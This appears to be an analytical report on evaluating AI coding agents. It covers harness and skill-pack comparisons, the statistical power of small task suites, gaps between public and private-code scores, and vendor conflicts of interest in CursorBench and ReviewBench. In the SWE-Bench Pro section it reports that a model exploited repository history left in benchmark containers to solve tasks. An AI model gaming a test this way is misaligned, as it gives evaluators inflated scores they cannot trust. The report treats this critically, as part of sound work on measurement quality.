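Fullscript gives enough detail to do this only for the harness test. The team ran Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and in Pi, the minimal harness that Databricks also tried. To explain why Pi is small, its author argues in *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent* (Zechner, 2025) that controlling exactly what a model reads gives better code, and that existing harnesses make this very hard.

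| | Claude Code | Pi |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved, of 36 | 18 | 22 |
| Mean value score | 87.0 | 89.4 |
| Input tokens | 61.9 million | 35.3 million |
| Cost of all 36 tasks | $35.28 | $22.66 |
| Average time per task | 4 min 1 s | 6 min 38 s |

The verdicts matched on 30 tasks. Pi resolved four more tasks in total, so the other six must have split five to one in its favour.

| | Pi resolved | Pi failed |
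|---|---|---|
| Claude Code resolved | 17 | 1 |
| Claude Code failed | 5 | 13 |

The 30 matching tasks don't help to decide which harness is better. If the two were equally good, each of the remaining six would be like a coin toss. Six tosses have 64 equally likely outcomes, of which one gives Pi all six tasks and six give it exactly five, so the chance of Pi winning five or more is 7/64. The chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction is twice that, so equally good harnesses would produce one about 22% of the time (*p* = 0.22).

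This calculation is the exact version of McNemar's test. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) show in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* that this version is too cautious and misses real differences. They recommend the mid-*p* version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. Its error rate stayed within 5% in all 9,595 scenarios they examined. Here the mid-*p* version gives 0.125, still well above the usual threshold of 0.05.

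Pairing does make the estimate more precise. Pi's lead of 11 points has a 95% margin of about ±23 points if one ignores the pairing, and ±13 if one uses it. The gain depends on how often the two configurations disagree. Let *d* be the share of tasks that exactly one of them resolves, and *δ* the true gap. The number of tasks needed for 80% power is then approximately

*n* ≈ 7.85 (*d* − *δ*²) / *δ*²

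| Share of tasks with different verdicts | Tasks needed to detect 60% against 70% |
|---|---|
| 46% (as if the results were independent) | 353 |
| 30% | 228 |
| 17% (as with the two harnesses) | 123 |

Two harnesses running the same model usually agree more than two different models do, so the last row is probably optimistic for comparing models.

Another reason to doubt Pi's lead is that Sonnet in Claude Code resolved 22, 24 and 18 of the same 36 tasks in the team's three comparisons. The set-ups differed somewhat, but Pi's 22 is within that range, and it would have tied the first result and lost to the second.

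The cost result is much stronger. Pi cost $1.03 per resolved task and Claude Code $1.96. Even if Pi had resolved only 12 tasks, it would have been slightly cheaper per resolved task. Databricks had also found Pi cheaper, with about the same pass rate. Such comparisons are rare, according to generray's *is claude code a bad harness*, but an older one on command-line tasks also found Claude Code generally a little weaker and more expensive, except with Haiku. Fullscript recommends Claude Code for speed and Pi for a higher resolution rate, but its data better support choosing Pi for its lower cost.

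### Repeated runs and the number of tasks

The first improvement on the team's list is to run everything several times, which would help with only part of the problem. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging over repeated runs reduces only the prediction noise.

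In most of the benchmarks Wang studied, prediction noise was the larger part of the total noise in paired comparisons, so repeats were well worth the money. On HumanEval, for example, a set of 164 short programming problems, the gap between two models typically has to reach 11 points to be significant without pairing or averaging repeats, 8 points with either one, and 2 to 4 points with both.

Fullscript has far fewer tasks. Suppose their difficulty is spread evenly, so that a model's chance of success on a task is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and that the chances of two models have a correlation of 0.5. With 36 tasks and one run each, the smallest gap that a paired comparison would detect 80% of the time is about 30 points. Ten runs each would bring that down to 16 points, and no number of runs would bring it below 13. Only more tasks would. (Lowering the temperature, the setting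 that controls a model's randomness, is no substitute. Fullscript saw verdicts change even at zero, and Miller warns that a lower temperature changes the behaviour under test.)

### The grid of skill packs

The team also tested two skill packs on the 23 code tasks. One was Jesse Vincent's Superpowers, which encourages an agent to plan its work and to write a failing test before the code (Willison 2025, *Superpowers*). The other was "thermo-nuclear", a strict review of code quality.

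| Model | No pack | Superpowers | Thermo-nuclear | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 15 | 17 | 16 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 15 | 13 | 15 |

Fullscript writes that "ten of twelve setups matched or beat their baseline", but three of the twelve are the baselines. Of the other nine, seven did better, one tied and one did worse, with an average gain of 0.8 tasks. These results are weaker evidence of a consistent benefit than they appear, because the three in each row share one baseline run. If Sonnet failed a single task by chance in that run, all three of its apparent gains disappear.

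The team also concludes that skills "reliably moved" the safety-rule tasks, where Opus went from 4 resolved to 6 and Sonnet from 5 to 7. If two tasks improve and none gets worse, the exact *p* is 0.5. The team singled out this family after looking at the results for several, and with that many small groups, one will often show a gain of two by luck. The team's first two comparisons suggest the opposite, because Opus resolved five more tasks after the team switched its skills off.

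Hidden tests are also a poor way to judge the second pack. Cursor's *thermo-nuclear-code-quality-review-subagent* describes an audit of maintainability and structure. An agent that used it well might write much cleaner code and pass the same tests.

Larger studies have found little average benefit from skills. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 98 public skills on ten tasks each, with and without the skill, in four configurations. The average share of checks passed rose from 76.6% to 76.9%. Four skills helped significantly and two did harm, but at a 5% threshold, chance could produce about five such results among 98. At least one of the benefits has a plausible cause, though. The skill led agents to use a configuration library that the tasks expected, and in half the runs without the skill, agents never added it.

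In *Signal or Noise?*, Yang and Fan (2026) tested 31 web-development skills on four models. On average, adding a relevant skill lowered the share of tasks solved within two attempts by 1.3 to 4.2 points and raised token costs by at least 72%. For two of the models, an irrelevant skill of the same length caused most of the same harm, so the extra text itself seems to have been the problem. A skill's effect on one model was almost no help in predicting its effect on another. Superpowers teaches a way of working rather than facts about a framework, so its effects may differ. Still, these results support Fullscript's more cautious advice to test a skill on the model and the kind of work one plans to use it for.

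### Why a realistic suite saturates

Most of a team's commits are routine, so a suite that matches them will consist mostly of tasks that every good model can do. All three Claude models and GLM-5 resolved every recommendation-logic task. Such tasks raise every score equally, so they can't separate the models, and neither can tasks that every model fails. In the harness comparison, both configurations resolved the same 17 tasks and failed the same 13, so the other six decided the result.

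Some of those 13 may be hard and others faulty. On one task, both harnesses guessed the same wrong name for an environment variable. If neither the brief nor the repository gives that name, the test is unfair, like the one that called `allocate_cents` in the billing example.

Suppose a team has 100 tasks, 80 of them routine. Two models resolve all the routine tasks, but one resolves 60% of the hard ones and the other 40%, so they score 92% and 88%. If the team replaces 30 routine tasks with hard ones, the scores become 80% and 70%. The gap is easier to see, but neither score now describes the team's ordinary work, and a manager might pay for an expensive model whose advantage seldom matters.

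A team can avoid this by scoring the two groups separately and weighting them by their real shares. With 50 tasks of each kind, the second suite gives 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 60% = 92% for the better model, as before. But the standard error of the gap falls from 3.1 points to 2.0, because the team has more of the tasks on which the models differ. This works only if the team knows how common hard tasks are.

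Fullscript plans to add more boundary tasks, partly from incidents and near misses. If one of the models under test wrote the code that caused those incidents, the new tasks will put it at a disadvantage, as in Edward Yang's collection of failures. Hard tasks also still need a large sample. Wang notes that one success is impressive when nobody expected any, as with a famous open problem. But once models solve some tasks and fail others, the usual statistics apply, and each long run yields only a pass or a fail. Partial credit could provide more information per run, but Fullscript's version mostly repeats the pass rate.

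### Sonnet as the default

Fullscript recommends Sonnet as the default, Haiku for routine, low-stakes work, and Opus for changes to the output format. It says that the benchmark is a proof of concept and that the noise between single runs exceeds the gaps between models. The noise does exceed the gap between Sonnet and Opus, but not the gap between every pair of models.

The second round gives good evidence that Sonnet is better than Haiku on the suite as a whole. Sonnet resolved ten more tasks, and the exact test gives a *p* below 0.05 unless Haiku resolved at least six tasks that Sonnet failed, which would be surprising because Haiku resolved only 14 in total. But Sonnet's advantage may have little to do with writing code. Without skill packs, Haiku resolved 14 of the 23 code tasks and Sonnet 15, so most of the gap probably comes from the other 13 tasks.

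The figures show no clear difference between Sonnet and Opus. But if the two disagree on a sixth of the tasks, the margin of error is about 13 points either way, so Opus could be ten points better. Sonnet cost less than half as much as Opus, so it is a sensible choice when nobody can tell which is better. If all three models were tied, though, the same argument would favor Haiku, which cost 42% less per resolved task than Sonnet. Sonnet is a better choice than Haiku only if the extra tasks it solves save enough of a developer's time.

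The case for using Opus on format changes is very weak. Opus resolved two of the four tasks in that family and Haiku none, and the post doesn't give Sonnet's result. Even if one model had resolved all four tasks and the other none, the exact *p* would have been 0.125, so no result could have been significant. The team had warned in an earlier post that twenty examples are enough to catch obvious failures but "not enough to measure small regressions with confidence".

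Even if Opus really does resolve two more tasks than Sonnet, as it did in the second round, whether it is worth its price also depends on what "cost/run" means, which Fullscript doesn't define. Sonnet's figure is $3.91, but running Sonnet on all 36 tasks in Claude Code later cost $35.28, or $0.98 per task.

| If "cost/run" is the price of | Cost of each extra task Opus resolves |
|---|---|
| all 36 tasks | $2.50 |
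| one task | $90 |
| neither, with Sonnet at $0.98 per task and the same price ratio | $23 |

Opus would be a bargain at $2.50 and hard to justify at $90. At $23, the decision would depend on whether a failed task takes up more or less than about twenty minutes of a developer's time. Fullscript lists cost per resolved task among the things it still has to measure properly.

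## How scores on private code differ from scores on public code

Databricks and Fullscript each tested agents on code that nobody outside each company had seen. This is worth the trouble only if the results differ from those of public benchmarks. There is fairly good evidence that agents score lower on private code, though privacy may not be the cause. There is weaker evidence that they rank in a different order, and almost none about whether they fail for different reasons.

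### GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 on startups' code

The most direct comparison comes from SWE-Bench Pro, which has both public and private tasks. Scale AI took 731 public tasks from 11 open-source repositories, then bought code from 18 startups and made another 276 tasks from it. It keeps the tasks in this commercial set private but publishes scores on them.

In September 2025, Scale AI announced that GPT-5 solved 23.1% of the public tasks and 14.9% of the commercial ones, and that Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% and 17.8%. A revision of the paper two months later reports results for more models and for GPT-5 at a higher effort setting.

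| Model | Public set | Commercial set | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 25.9% | 15.7% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.5% | 10.1% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% | 27% |

Every model did worse on the commercial set. If the tasks are independent, GPT-5's original drop of 8.2 points has a 95% margin of error of about 5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Opus's drop of 4.9 points is just within its margin of error.

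But the tasks come in groups, one per repository, and repositories differ a great deal. On some public ones every model solved under 10% of the tasks, while on others some models solved over half. Suppose a model's true success rate varies between repositories with a standard deviation of 12 points. The margin on a comparison of 11 repositories with 18 others is then

1.96 × 12 × √(1/11 + 1/18) ≈ 9 points

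A drop of 8 points could therefore be due to the particular repositories Scale AI happened to choose. The fact that every model's score dropped doesn't rule this out, because all the models were tested on the same repositories.

### The scores in 2026

By September 2026, the best score on the commercial set had risen from 17.8% to 51.5%. Four models on Scale AI's leaderboards used the same harness, mini-swe-agent, for both the public and commercial sets.

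| Model | Public set | Commercial set | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% ± 3.1 | 51.5% ± 5.5 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4, very high effort | 59.1% ± 3.6 | 43.4% ± 6.0 | 15.7 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% ± 3.6 | 44.7% ± 6.1 | 10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% ± 3.6 | 47.1% ± 6.1 | 4.8 |

Newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, have no entry on either leaderboard.

The leaderboards appear to show much larger drops for older models, but most of the gap for Claude Sonnet 4 comes from a difference in the agent's budget. According to Scale AI, its 42.7% on the public leaderboard is from a run with no cost limit and up to 250 turns (steps in which the model acts and sees the result), while its 9.1% on the commercial leaderboard is from the 2025 comparison, which allowed 50 turns. Its earlier public score under the 50-turn limit was 17.6%, which makes the drop 8.5 points,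 about a quarter of the 33.6-point difference between the leaderboards.

Leakage may also have affected the newer scores. In March 2026 a user of mini-swe-agent reported that the containers for Scale AI's benchmark included each repository's full history, and that Opus 4.6 had exploited it on 21 of 100 tasks. The harness's maintainers closed the report within a week, but Scale AI hasn't said which version produced which score. If only one of the two sets included the history, it would have distorted the gap between their scores.

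### Whether the ranking changes

Muse Spark 1.1 leads the four models on both sets, but GPT-5.4 drops from second on the public set to last on the commercial set, and Opus 4.6 rises from last to second. GPT-5.4 leads Opus by 7.2 points on the public set, more than the margin of error of about 5. Opus leads by 3.7 points on the commercial set, where the margin of error is nearly 9, so it isn't clear which is better on that set.

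The gap between the two models' scores shifts by 10.9 points from the public set to the private one, with a margin of error of about 9.9 points. This would be reasonable evidence of a real change if someone had picked these two models in advance, but they have the largest shift of the six possible pairs among the four models. GPT-5.4's public lead may not carry over to a buyer's private code, but the result doesn't show that Opus is the better choice.

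The same uncertainty applies to the older models. In 2025, GPT-5 led on the public set and Opus 4.1 led on the commercial set, but Opus's lead was only 2.1 points, or about six tasks.

### What is known about the failures

Scale AI sorted failed runs by cause only for the public set, to avoid leaking commercial code. GPT-5 judged each failed run by reading its last 20 turns and assigning one cause. GPT-5 itself had 541 failed runs, and in 380 of them it submitted no change because it had misused its tools. Claude Sonnet 4 often ran out of space in its context window, and Opus 4.1 usually submitted an incorrect change.

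Misusing tools and running out of context window probably depend more on the harness than on whose code it is. A company could check this by sorting its agents' failures on public and private tasks into Scale AI's categories. It would also want to add categories of its own, such as breaking an unwritten company rule.

### Real-SWE: 640 runs on ten tasks

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark of ten tasks on code licensed from companies, including an events app with over 200,000 users and a consumer finance platform. In one task, a service has been issuing invoices without tax, and the agent has to fix this before billing reopens on Monday. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some use an outside tax service, and some charge no tax, while certain customers are exempt everywhere. The agent also has to report each settled sale back to the tax service.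 The brief explains all this in business terms, and the agent has to find the relevant code itself.

Eight configurations attempted every task eight times, which makes 640 runs.

| Model | Harness | Successful runs, of 80 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 31 | 38.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 27 | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini CLI | 25 | 31.2% |
| GLM 5.3 | Claude Code | 23 | 28.8% |
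| Grok 4.6 | Grok Build | 19 | 23.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Muse Code | 19 | 23.8% |
| Kimi K3 | Kimi Code | 15 | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 13 | 16.2% |

Eighty runs per configuration sounds like a lot, but they say little about how the configuration would do on other tasks. Let *p* be its chance of solving a given task, which varies from task to task. With *n* tasks and *k* runs of each, the standard error of the score, as an estimate for all tasks of this kind, is given by

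SE² = Var(*p*) / *n* + E[*p*(1 − *p*)] / (*nk*)

As with Fullscript's 36 tasks, more runs reduce only the second term. The first term is usually large because an agent tends to solve some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. For example, *p* might average 38.8%, as it does for Fable 5.1, with a standard deviation of 35 points between tasks.

| Design | Total runs | Approximate 95% margin |
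|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks, 1 run each | 10 | ±30 points |
| 10 tasks, 8 runs each | 80 | ±23 points |
| 10 tasks, unlimited runs each | unlimited | ±22 points |
| 80 tasks, 1 run each | 80 | ±11 points |

Using 80 different tasks for the same number of runs would have halved the margin, but the tasks would have taken far more work to build, since each Real-SWE task needs its own working copies of services such as the tax authority and the ledger.

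The eight runs measure performance on these ten tasks fairly well, but the margin of error on a gap between two configurations is still about 10 points, so Fable 5.1's five-point lead over GPT-6 Astra could be luck. The lead is also equal to half a task, so their order could easily reverse if Specific Labs replaced one task with another that GPT-6 Astra always solves and Fable 5.1 never does.

Real-SWE has no matching set of public tasks, so its low scores don't show that private code is harder. They could equally come from the complicated business rules in its tasks.

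### Privacy, familiarity and difficulty

Models could score lower on private code because they haven't seen the solutions in training, or because they don't know the codebase. Seeing solutions in training does raise scores on older benchmarks. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every leading model tested could reproduce the reference fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. It also reports that models that had seen a task in training were more likely to solve it.

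It is less clear that memorisation explains the gap in SWE-Bench Pro. Scale AI chose public repositories with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes software built on the code to release their own source on the same terms. It expected model makers to avoid training on such code, but it also presents the lower scores on commercial code as evidence of how well models generalise beyond memorised solutions. These claims are in tension, because memorised solutions can account for the drop only if the licences failed to keep the public tasks out of training data.

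Scale AI also keeps a held-out set of 858 tasks from 12 other copyleft repositories. The code is public but the tasks are unpublished, so a drop in scores from the public set to the held-out set would suggest that models had trained on the published tasks. If scores dropped only on the commercial set, the more likely cause would be unfamiliar code or harder tasks.

Scores can also drop just as far when all the code is public. In *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks*, Vergopoulos, Mueller and Vechev (2025) built SetUpAgent, which automatically installs the historical dependencies of old code. They used it to make one benchmark from hundreds of repositories, compared with SWE-bench's 12, and another from applications instead of libraries. Agents' success rates were up to 60% lower than on SWE-bench. That figure appears to be relative, in which case a rate of 20%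 would fall to 8%, a steeper drop than any in Scale AI's comparison.

All of this code was public, so moving to more ordinary code can produce a drop of this size even when the code isn't private. The issues were less clearly written and the fixes more complex, which probably explains much of the drop. Familiarity may explain some of it too, since models have presumably read more about famous libraries than about obscure applications, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of privacy.

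SWE-bench Verified, the subset of SWE-bench that people checked by hand, is especially far from ordinary work. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) found that nearly half of its 500 tasks come from Django and over 80% from just five projects. Annotators estimated that an engineer who knew the code could finish 39% of the tasks within 15 minutes and another 52% within an hour. Half the issues date from 2020 or earlier. Brand and Denain doubted that scores would carry over to closed-source code, and Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". When a team compares a model's score on Verified with its score on the team's own repository, the language, the size of the tasks and the clarity of the briefs differ, as well as the privacy of the code.

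The mix of tasks alone can create a large gap between public and private scores, for example if small changes make up 80% of a public benchmark and 30% of a private one.

| Benchmark | Small changes solved | Large changes solved | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 60% | 30% | 54% |
| Private, if privacy has no effect | 60% | 30% | 39% |
| Private, if privacy costs 5 points on every task | 55% | 25% | 34% |

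In the last row, the private score is 20 points below the public one, but only five of those points are due to the code being private. To find this out, an evaluator has to compare scores on public and private tasks that require changes of similar size.

Shayanfar and colleagues offer a way to do this with finer categories than "small" and "large". Their measures include the share of a repository's directories that a change reaches and the share of the last 180 days' commits that touched the same files. Across 14,922 runs of six configurations, the tasks that agents solved tended to require changes that were less spread out and affected less central code. In the billing example, the switch from whole cents to tenths of a cent would score high on both measures, and the fix for the lost cent would score low. A company can calculate these numbers for its own past changes and pick public tasks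 with a similar profile. The match would still be imperfect, because the measures don't capture how vague a task's requirements are or how much knowledge of the business it takes.

The completeness of a task's brief affects scores at least as much as the shape of the code change. When Scale AI removed the lists of requirements and interfaces from its public tasks, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. Both models lost more here than they did between public and commercial code. Much of this drop was probably due to unfair grading, since the tests required names that the shorter briefs no longer included. Slightly less complete briefs for the commercial tasks could therefore explain a good part of the gap between public and commercial scores. A higher share of faulty tests could too, but outsiders can't check the commercial tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal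 from noise coding evaluations* judged about 30% of the public tasks broken.

Scores on private code can also be high. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 87% of Databricks' tasks, compared with the 69.2% its maker reports on Scale AI's benchmark. Databricks had chosen self-contained changes and rewritten the briefs by hand. GPT-5.6 Sol solved only 14.6% of the private tasks in Microsoft's Change2Task, most of which had little more than a pull request's title as a brief. Both codebases were private, so something else must explain the difference. The obvious candidates are the selection of tasks and the quality of the briefs.

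### Relevance to the owner and comparison with others

A company choosing an agent for its own code doesn't need to separate these effects, as long as the benchmark tasks resemble its future work. The causes matter more once it tries to improve the results. It can clarify vague briefs, and context files may help with unfamiliar code, but neither would do much for a change that is simply difficult.

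A company that builds a private benchmark gives up the ability to compare its scores with anyone else's. Opus 4.8 solved 87% of the tasks at Databricks and 26 of 36, or 72%, in one round at Fullscript. The tasks, briefs and grading all differed, so the gap doesn't show that Fullscript's code is harder or that Databricks uses the model better. Neither company can run the other's benchmark to find out. Rankings carry over somewhat better than scores, but even a clear lead on public benchmarks can disappear on private ones, as happened with GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6.

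A private score also can't be checked against other teams' results. A team that gets 30% on a public benchmark where others get 60% with the same configuration knows that something is wrong with its set-up, but if it scores low on its own tasks, it might blame the model. To guard against this, the team can run a few dozen public tasks through the same harness and grader, with the same limits on turns and cost as a published result. A large shortfall would point to a fault such as a missing tool or a timeout that is too short. The extra runs cost money and are of little help in choosing which agent to buy, so it makes sense to do them only when setting up the benchmark and after any change to the harness.

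## CursorBench and ReviewBench: benchmarks scored by the seller

Cursor, which makes a widely used coding tool, ranks models on a private benchmark and sells one of them, Composer. GitHub built a benchmark for AI code review and sells an AI reviewer, Copilot. A seller that builds its own benchmark chooses the tasks, settings and grading rules, and each choice can help its product, even unintentionally. Databricks and Fullscript did not enter coding models of their own in their benchmarks.

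### How Cursor turns sessions into tasks

Cursor's engineers use its agent for their daily work, and a tool called Cursor Blame traces committed code back to the request that led the agent to write it. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026) explains that Cursor collects these requests with the changes the engineers submitted, cleans them up, and uses them as CursorBench tasks. Each task therefore starts from what an engineer typed, whereas a builder who starts from a pull request has to write the brief afterwards, usually knowing the solution.

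The briefs are short and vague because developers write that way. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes two. One is a stack trace, the list of function calls that led to a crash, followed by the word "fix". The other blames the wrong module, to test whether the agent challenges the user or pursues the user's mistake.

Such requests have several good answers, and fixed hidden tests would reject some of them. Cursor instead uses an agent grader that can accept different solutions, so the score depends on a model's judgement. The grading covers correctness, code quality, efficiency and the tested agent's behaviour, according to TestingCatalog's *Cursor debuts CursorBench-3 to evaluate coding agents*.

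Tracing tasks back from commits also favours whichever model the engineers already use, because a request that led nowhere leaves no commit to trace. This is nearly the reverse of Edward Yang's rule, which admits only failures. Suppose a request enters the collection only if model A solved it. With the same notation as before, A's expected score on a rerun is

E[*p*²] / E[*p*] = *μ*<sub>A</sub> + Var(*p*) / *μ*<sub>A</sub>

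With the earlier numbers (an average of 70% and a variance of 0.04), A would score about 76%, while an equally good model with unrelated strengths would score 70%. The real effect at Cursor is probably smaller, since its engineers use several models and can correct an agent's work before committing it, but Composer would still have some advantage on every task it had helped to supply.

### Changes to the task set

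Cursor refreshes the tasks every two or three months. The average number of lines and files per task roughly doubled between the first version and the third. Cursor's changelog lists the later changes.

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 3.0 | Editing, refactoring and bug fixing |
| 3.1 | Added codebase understanding, bug finding, planning and code review; improved the grading of some edits |
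| 3.2 | Added instruction following and advanced tool use |
| 4.0 (September 2026) | Added longer problems, including investigation, working out the user's intent, managing jobs and keeping to a design |
| 4.1 | Modified the instruction-following problems; gave agents more time |

Refreshing the tasks limits contamination and keeps the benchmark hard enough to separate new models. It also gives the seller regular opportunities to change the ranking, which even a modest revision can do. On version 4.0, Claude Sonnet 5.5 at extra high effort scored 53.1% and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort scored 52.9%. On version 4.1, Sonnet scored 49.9% and Argon 56.5%. Some of the change is presumably run-to-run variance, and the longer time limit may have helped Argon. Neither model belongs to Cursor, so there is no reason to suspect favouritism, but if a revision produced a similar shift in Composer's favour,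 outsiders could not tell whether favouritism was the cause.

### Composer 2.5 on Cursor's benchmark and elsewhere

Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May 2026 as a cheap alternative to Claude Opus 4.7. On CursorBench 3.1 at default effort, Composer scored 63.2% and Opus 61.6%, according to TechTimes' *Cursor's Composer 2.5 Matches Claude Opus 4.7 on Coding Benchmarks*. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that on several independent coding benchmarks, Composer came third, behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

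The score differences behind Composer's first place on CursorBench and third place elsewhere are small. Composer trailed Opus by 0.7 points on the public SWE-Bench Multilingual (79.8% to 80.5%) and led it by 1.6 on CursorBench, a swing of 2.3 points. Cursor warns on its leaderboard that small differences may not be statistically meaningful. These figures are compatible with Composer having a modest advantage on Cursor's own benchmark, or none.

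The choice of effort setting also affected the ranking. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency that analysed the launch, ranks Composer second to Opus 4.7 on the same version of CursorBench, presumably because it uses Opus's score at a higher effort setting. Comparing models at default effort is reasonable, since many customers never change the setting. But a seller who can see the results at every setting can choose which comparison to advertise.

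Composer's later results are harder to reconcile with deliberate favouritism. On an early November copy of Cursor's version 4.0 leaderboard, Composer 2.5 scored 27.7% and ranked 73rd of 81 configurations. Eleven configurations both scored higher and cost less per task. Claude Haiku 5.5 at medium effort, for example, solved 36.9% at $0.17 a task, against $0.68 for Composer. A company willing to rig its benchmark would probably not have published these results for a model whose main attraction was its price.

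Composer's fall from near the top on version 3.1 to near the bottom on version 4.0 doesn't settle whether version 3.1 was fair. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are missing from the version 4.0 table, so the fall reflects newer competitors as well as different tasks. Composer has no entry on version 4.1, but neither do the GLM and DeepSeek models, so its absence probably means little.

Copies of the leaderboard elsewhere can't resolve the question. Epoch AI publishes CursorBench results, for instance, but takes the scores from Cursor.

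### Explanations other than favouritism

Composer is available only through Cursor's editor and development kit, and Cursor trained it to use the tools there. When the model called a tool incorrectly during training, the developers inserted text suggesting better calls and used the corrected output to teach it. Composer should therefore do better in Cursor than in an unfamiliar harness. Changing the harness can affect a model's score by far more than the gap between Composer and Opus. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability* cites a test by the Princeton researcher Sayash Kapoor in which Opus 4.5 rose from 42% to 78% in a different harness. Cursor customers benefit from Composer's fit with Cursor in their daily work, so a score that includes it is not wrong for them.

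Composer may also have trained on tasks like those in CursorBench. Its developers used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for the previous version. In one kind, the model deletes a feature from an application and cleans up what is left, and a test checks that the application still works. This resembles the refactoring in CursorBench. Customers benefit if Composer has learned to refactor, but not if it has only learned Cursor's own codebase. The same problem can affect other companies' models. According to LLMReference's *CursorBench* (2026), Cursor disclosed that Grok 4.5 had a training-data advantage on version 3.2. Readers therefore know to discount that score, but not by how much.

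An outsider could separate these explanations by running Composer and its rivals inside Cursor on tasks from another company's code. If Composer kept its lead, the harness would be a likely cause. If it lost the lead, the cause would more likely be Cursor's tasks or grader. People could then test the grader by regrading some of the original CursorBench solutions without knowing which model wrote them.

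Digital Applied argues that no seller who controls the tasks, the budget and the harness can offer the independence that makes SWE-bench Verified trustworthy. SWE-bench Verified is a poor example, because its independence did not keep it out of training data. Anthropic, by contrast, calls Cursor an "unusually neutral judge" because it supports every major model. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, because its Claude Fable 5 had just set a CursorBench record of 72.9%. But Cursor does have a commercial reason to know which outside models work well, since its customers use them.

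Fable scored so high that Cursor's evaluators suspected cheating and read its logs on the hardest tasks. They concluded that the solutions were genuine. Reading the logs was sensible, but people tend to check results that surprise them. If a seller checks every unexpected win by a rival but none of its own product's wins, its corrections will only lower rivals' scores.

### The answer key in ReviewBench

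An AI code reviewer reads a proposed change and comments on the problems it finds. GitHub's ReviewBench, released in October 2026, tests such reviewers on 219 proposed changes from open-source projects. To calculate what share of the problems a reviewer catches, GitHub needs a complete list of them, which no one has.

*ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) describes GitHub's solution as "multi-source ground truth", an answer key that combines findings from more than one source. Copilot reportedly supplied 1,185 of the 2,623 findings counted as correct, or 45%.

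If that count is right, Copilot could have a large advantage even if every finding is valid. Suppose the changes contain 1,000 real bugs. Copilot finds 400, and the other sources together find 400, independently of Copilot. The two lists share 160 bugs, so the answer key has 640. A new reviewer that is as good as Copilot but has unrelated strengths finds 40% of all the bugs, and so about 40% of those in the key.

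| Answer key | Bugs in the key | Copilot | New reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accepted findings | 640 | 62.5% | 40% |
| Without those that only Copilot found | 400 | 40% | 40% |

Copilot's score rises because the 360 bugs that nobody found are missing from the key, and Copilot missed all of them. In practice, the advantage would be smaller if Copilot found different bugs on a second run, or if the new reviewer used the same underlying model and so found many of the same bugs. A simple remedy, shown in the last row, is to remove the bugs that only Copilot found from the key before scoring Copilot. Every other contributor needs the same treatment.

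Zhou and Carderera de Diego defend GitHub's benchmark by stressing that the pull requests are representative, that the key has several sources, and that GitHub calibrated the evaluation. Using several sources does reduce the problem. A key made only from Copilot's findings would be much worse, and with a key made only from human comments, valid bugs that people had overlooked would count as false alarms. The benchmark is also open, so competitors can examine it more closely than anyone outside Cursor can examine CursorBench. But the advantage in the table remains unless GitHub also corrects for which source found each bug.

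GitHub mainly needs the benchmark to compare versions of Copilot, and the conflict of interest matters less for that purpose. Pogorelec (2026), in *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change*, reports that at a budget of $3 per review, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of critical bugs, compared with 61.3% for the best single-model set-up. GitHub then tried its two cheaper review tiers on 1.4 million real pull requests, which protects against tuning a product to 219 examples. GitHub estimates that its Max tier catches 67% of issues at a median cost of $7.90 per review, and its Lite tier 57% at $0.19. A customer deciding whether ten more percentage points are worth 42 times the price still has to rely on GitHub's estimate or test both tiers on its own pull requests.

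### Answer keys from human reviewers

*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tested eight leading models on issues that human reviewers had flagged in 350 pull requests. The models saw only the changed lines and caught between 15% and 31% of the issues. These scores are much lower than GitHub's, but the tests differ in several ways, including how much of the code the models could see.

Whether the answer key comes from AI or human reviewers probably matters too. If AI reviewers overlap as much as the agents in PROBE did, most of them will score well against a key with many AI findings and worse against a human one. Qodo's *AI code review benchmarks* points out that human comments can't cover every valid issue, so neither kind of key is complete.

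A team that wants an agent to catch what its own reviewers catch may reasonably prefer the human key. *Evaluating code review agents with ReviewBench* (Hollon, 2026) describes how the software company LangChain built such a key for a separate benchmark with the same name as GitHub's. LangChain turned comments by trusted reviewers in its own repository into specific issues and packaged them as tasks for Harbor, the tool that Zencoder used.

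### Sellers grading their own products

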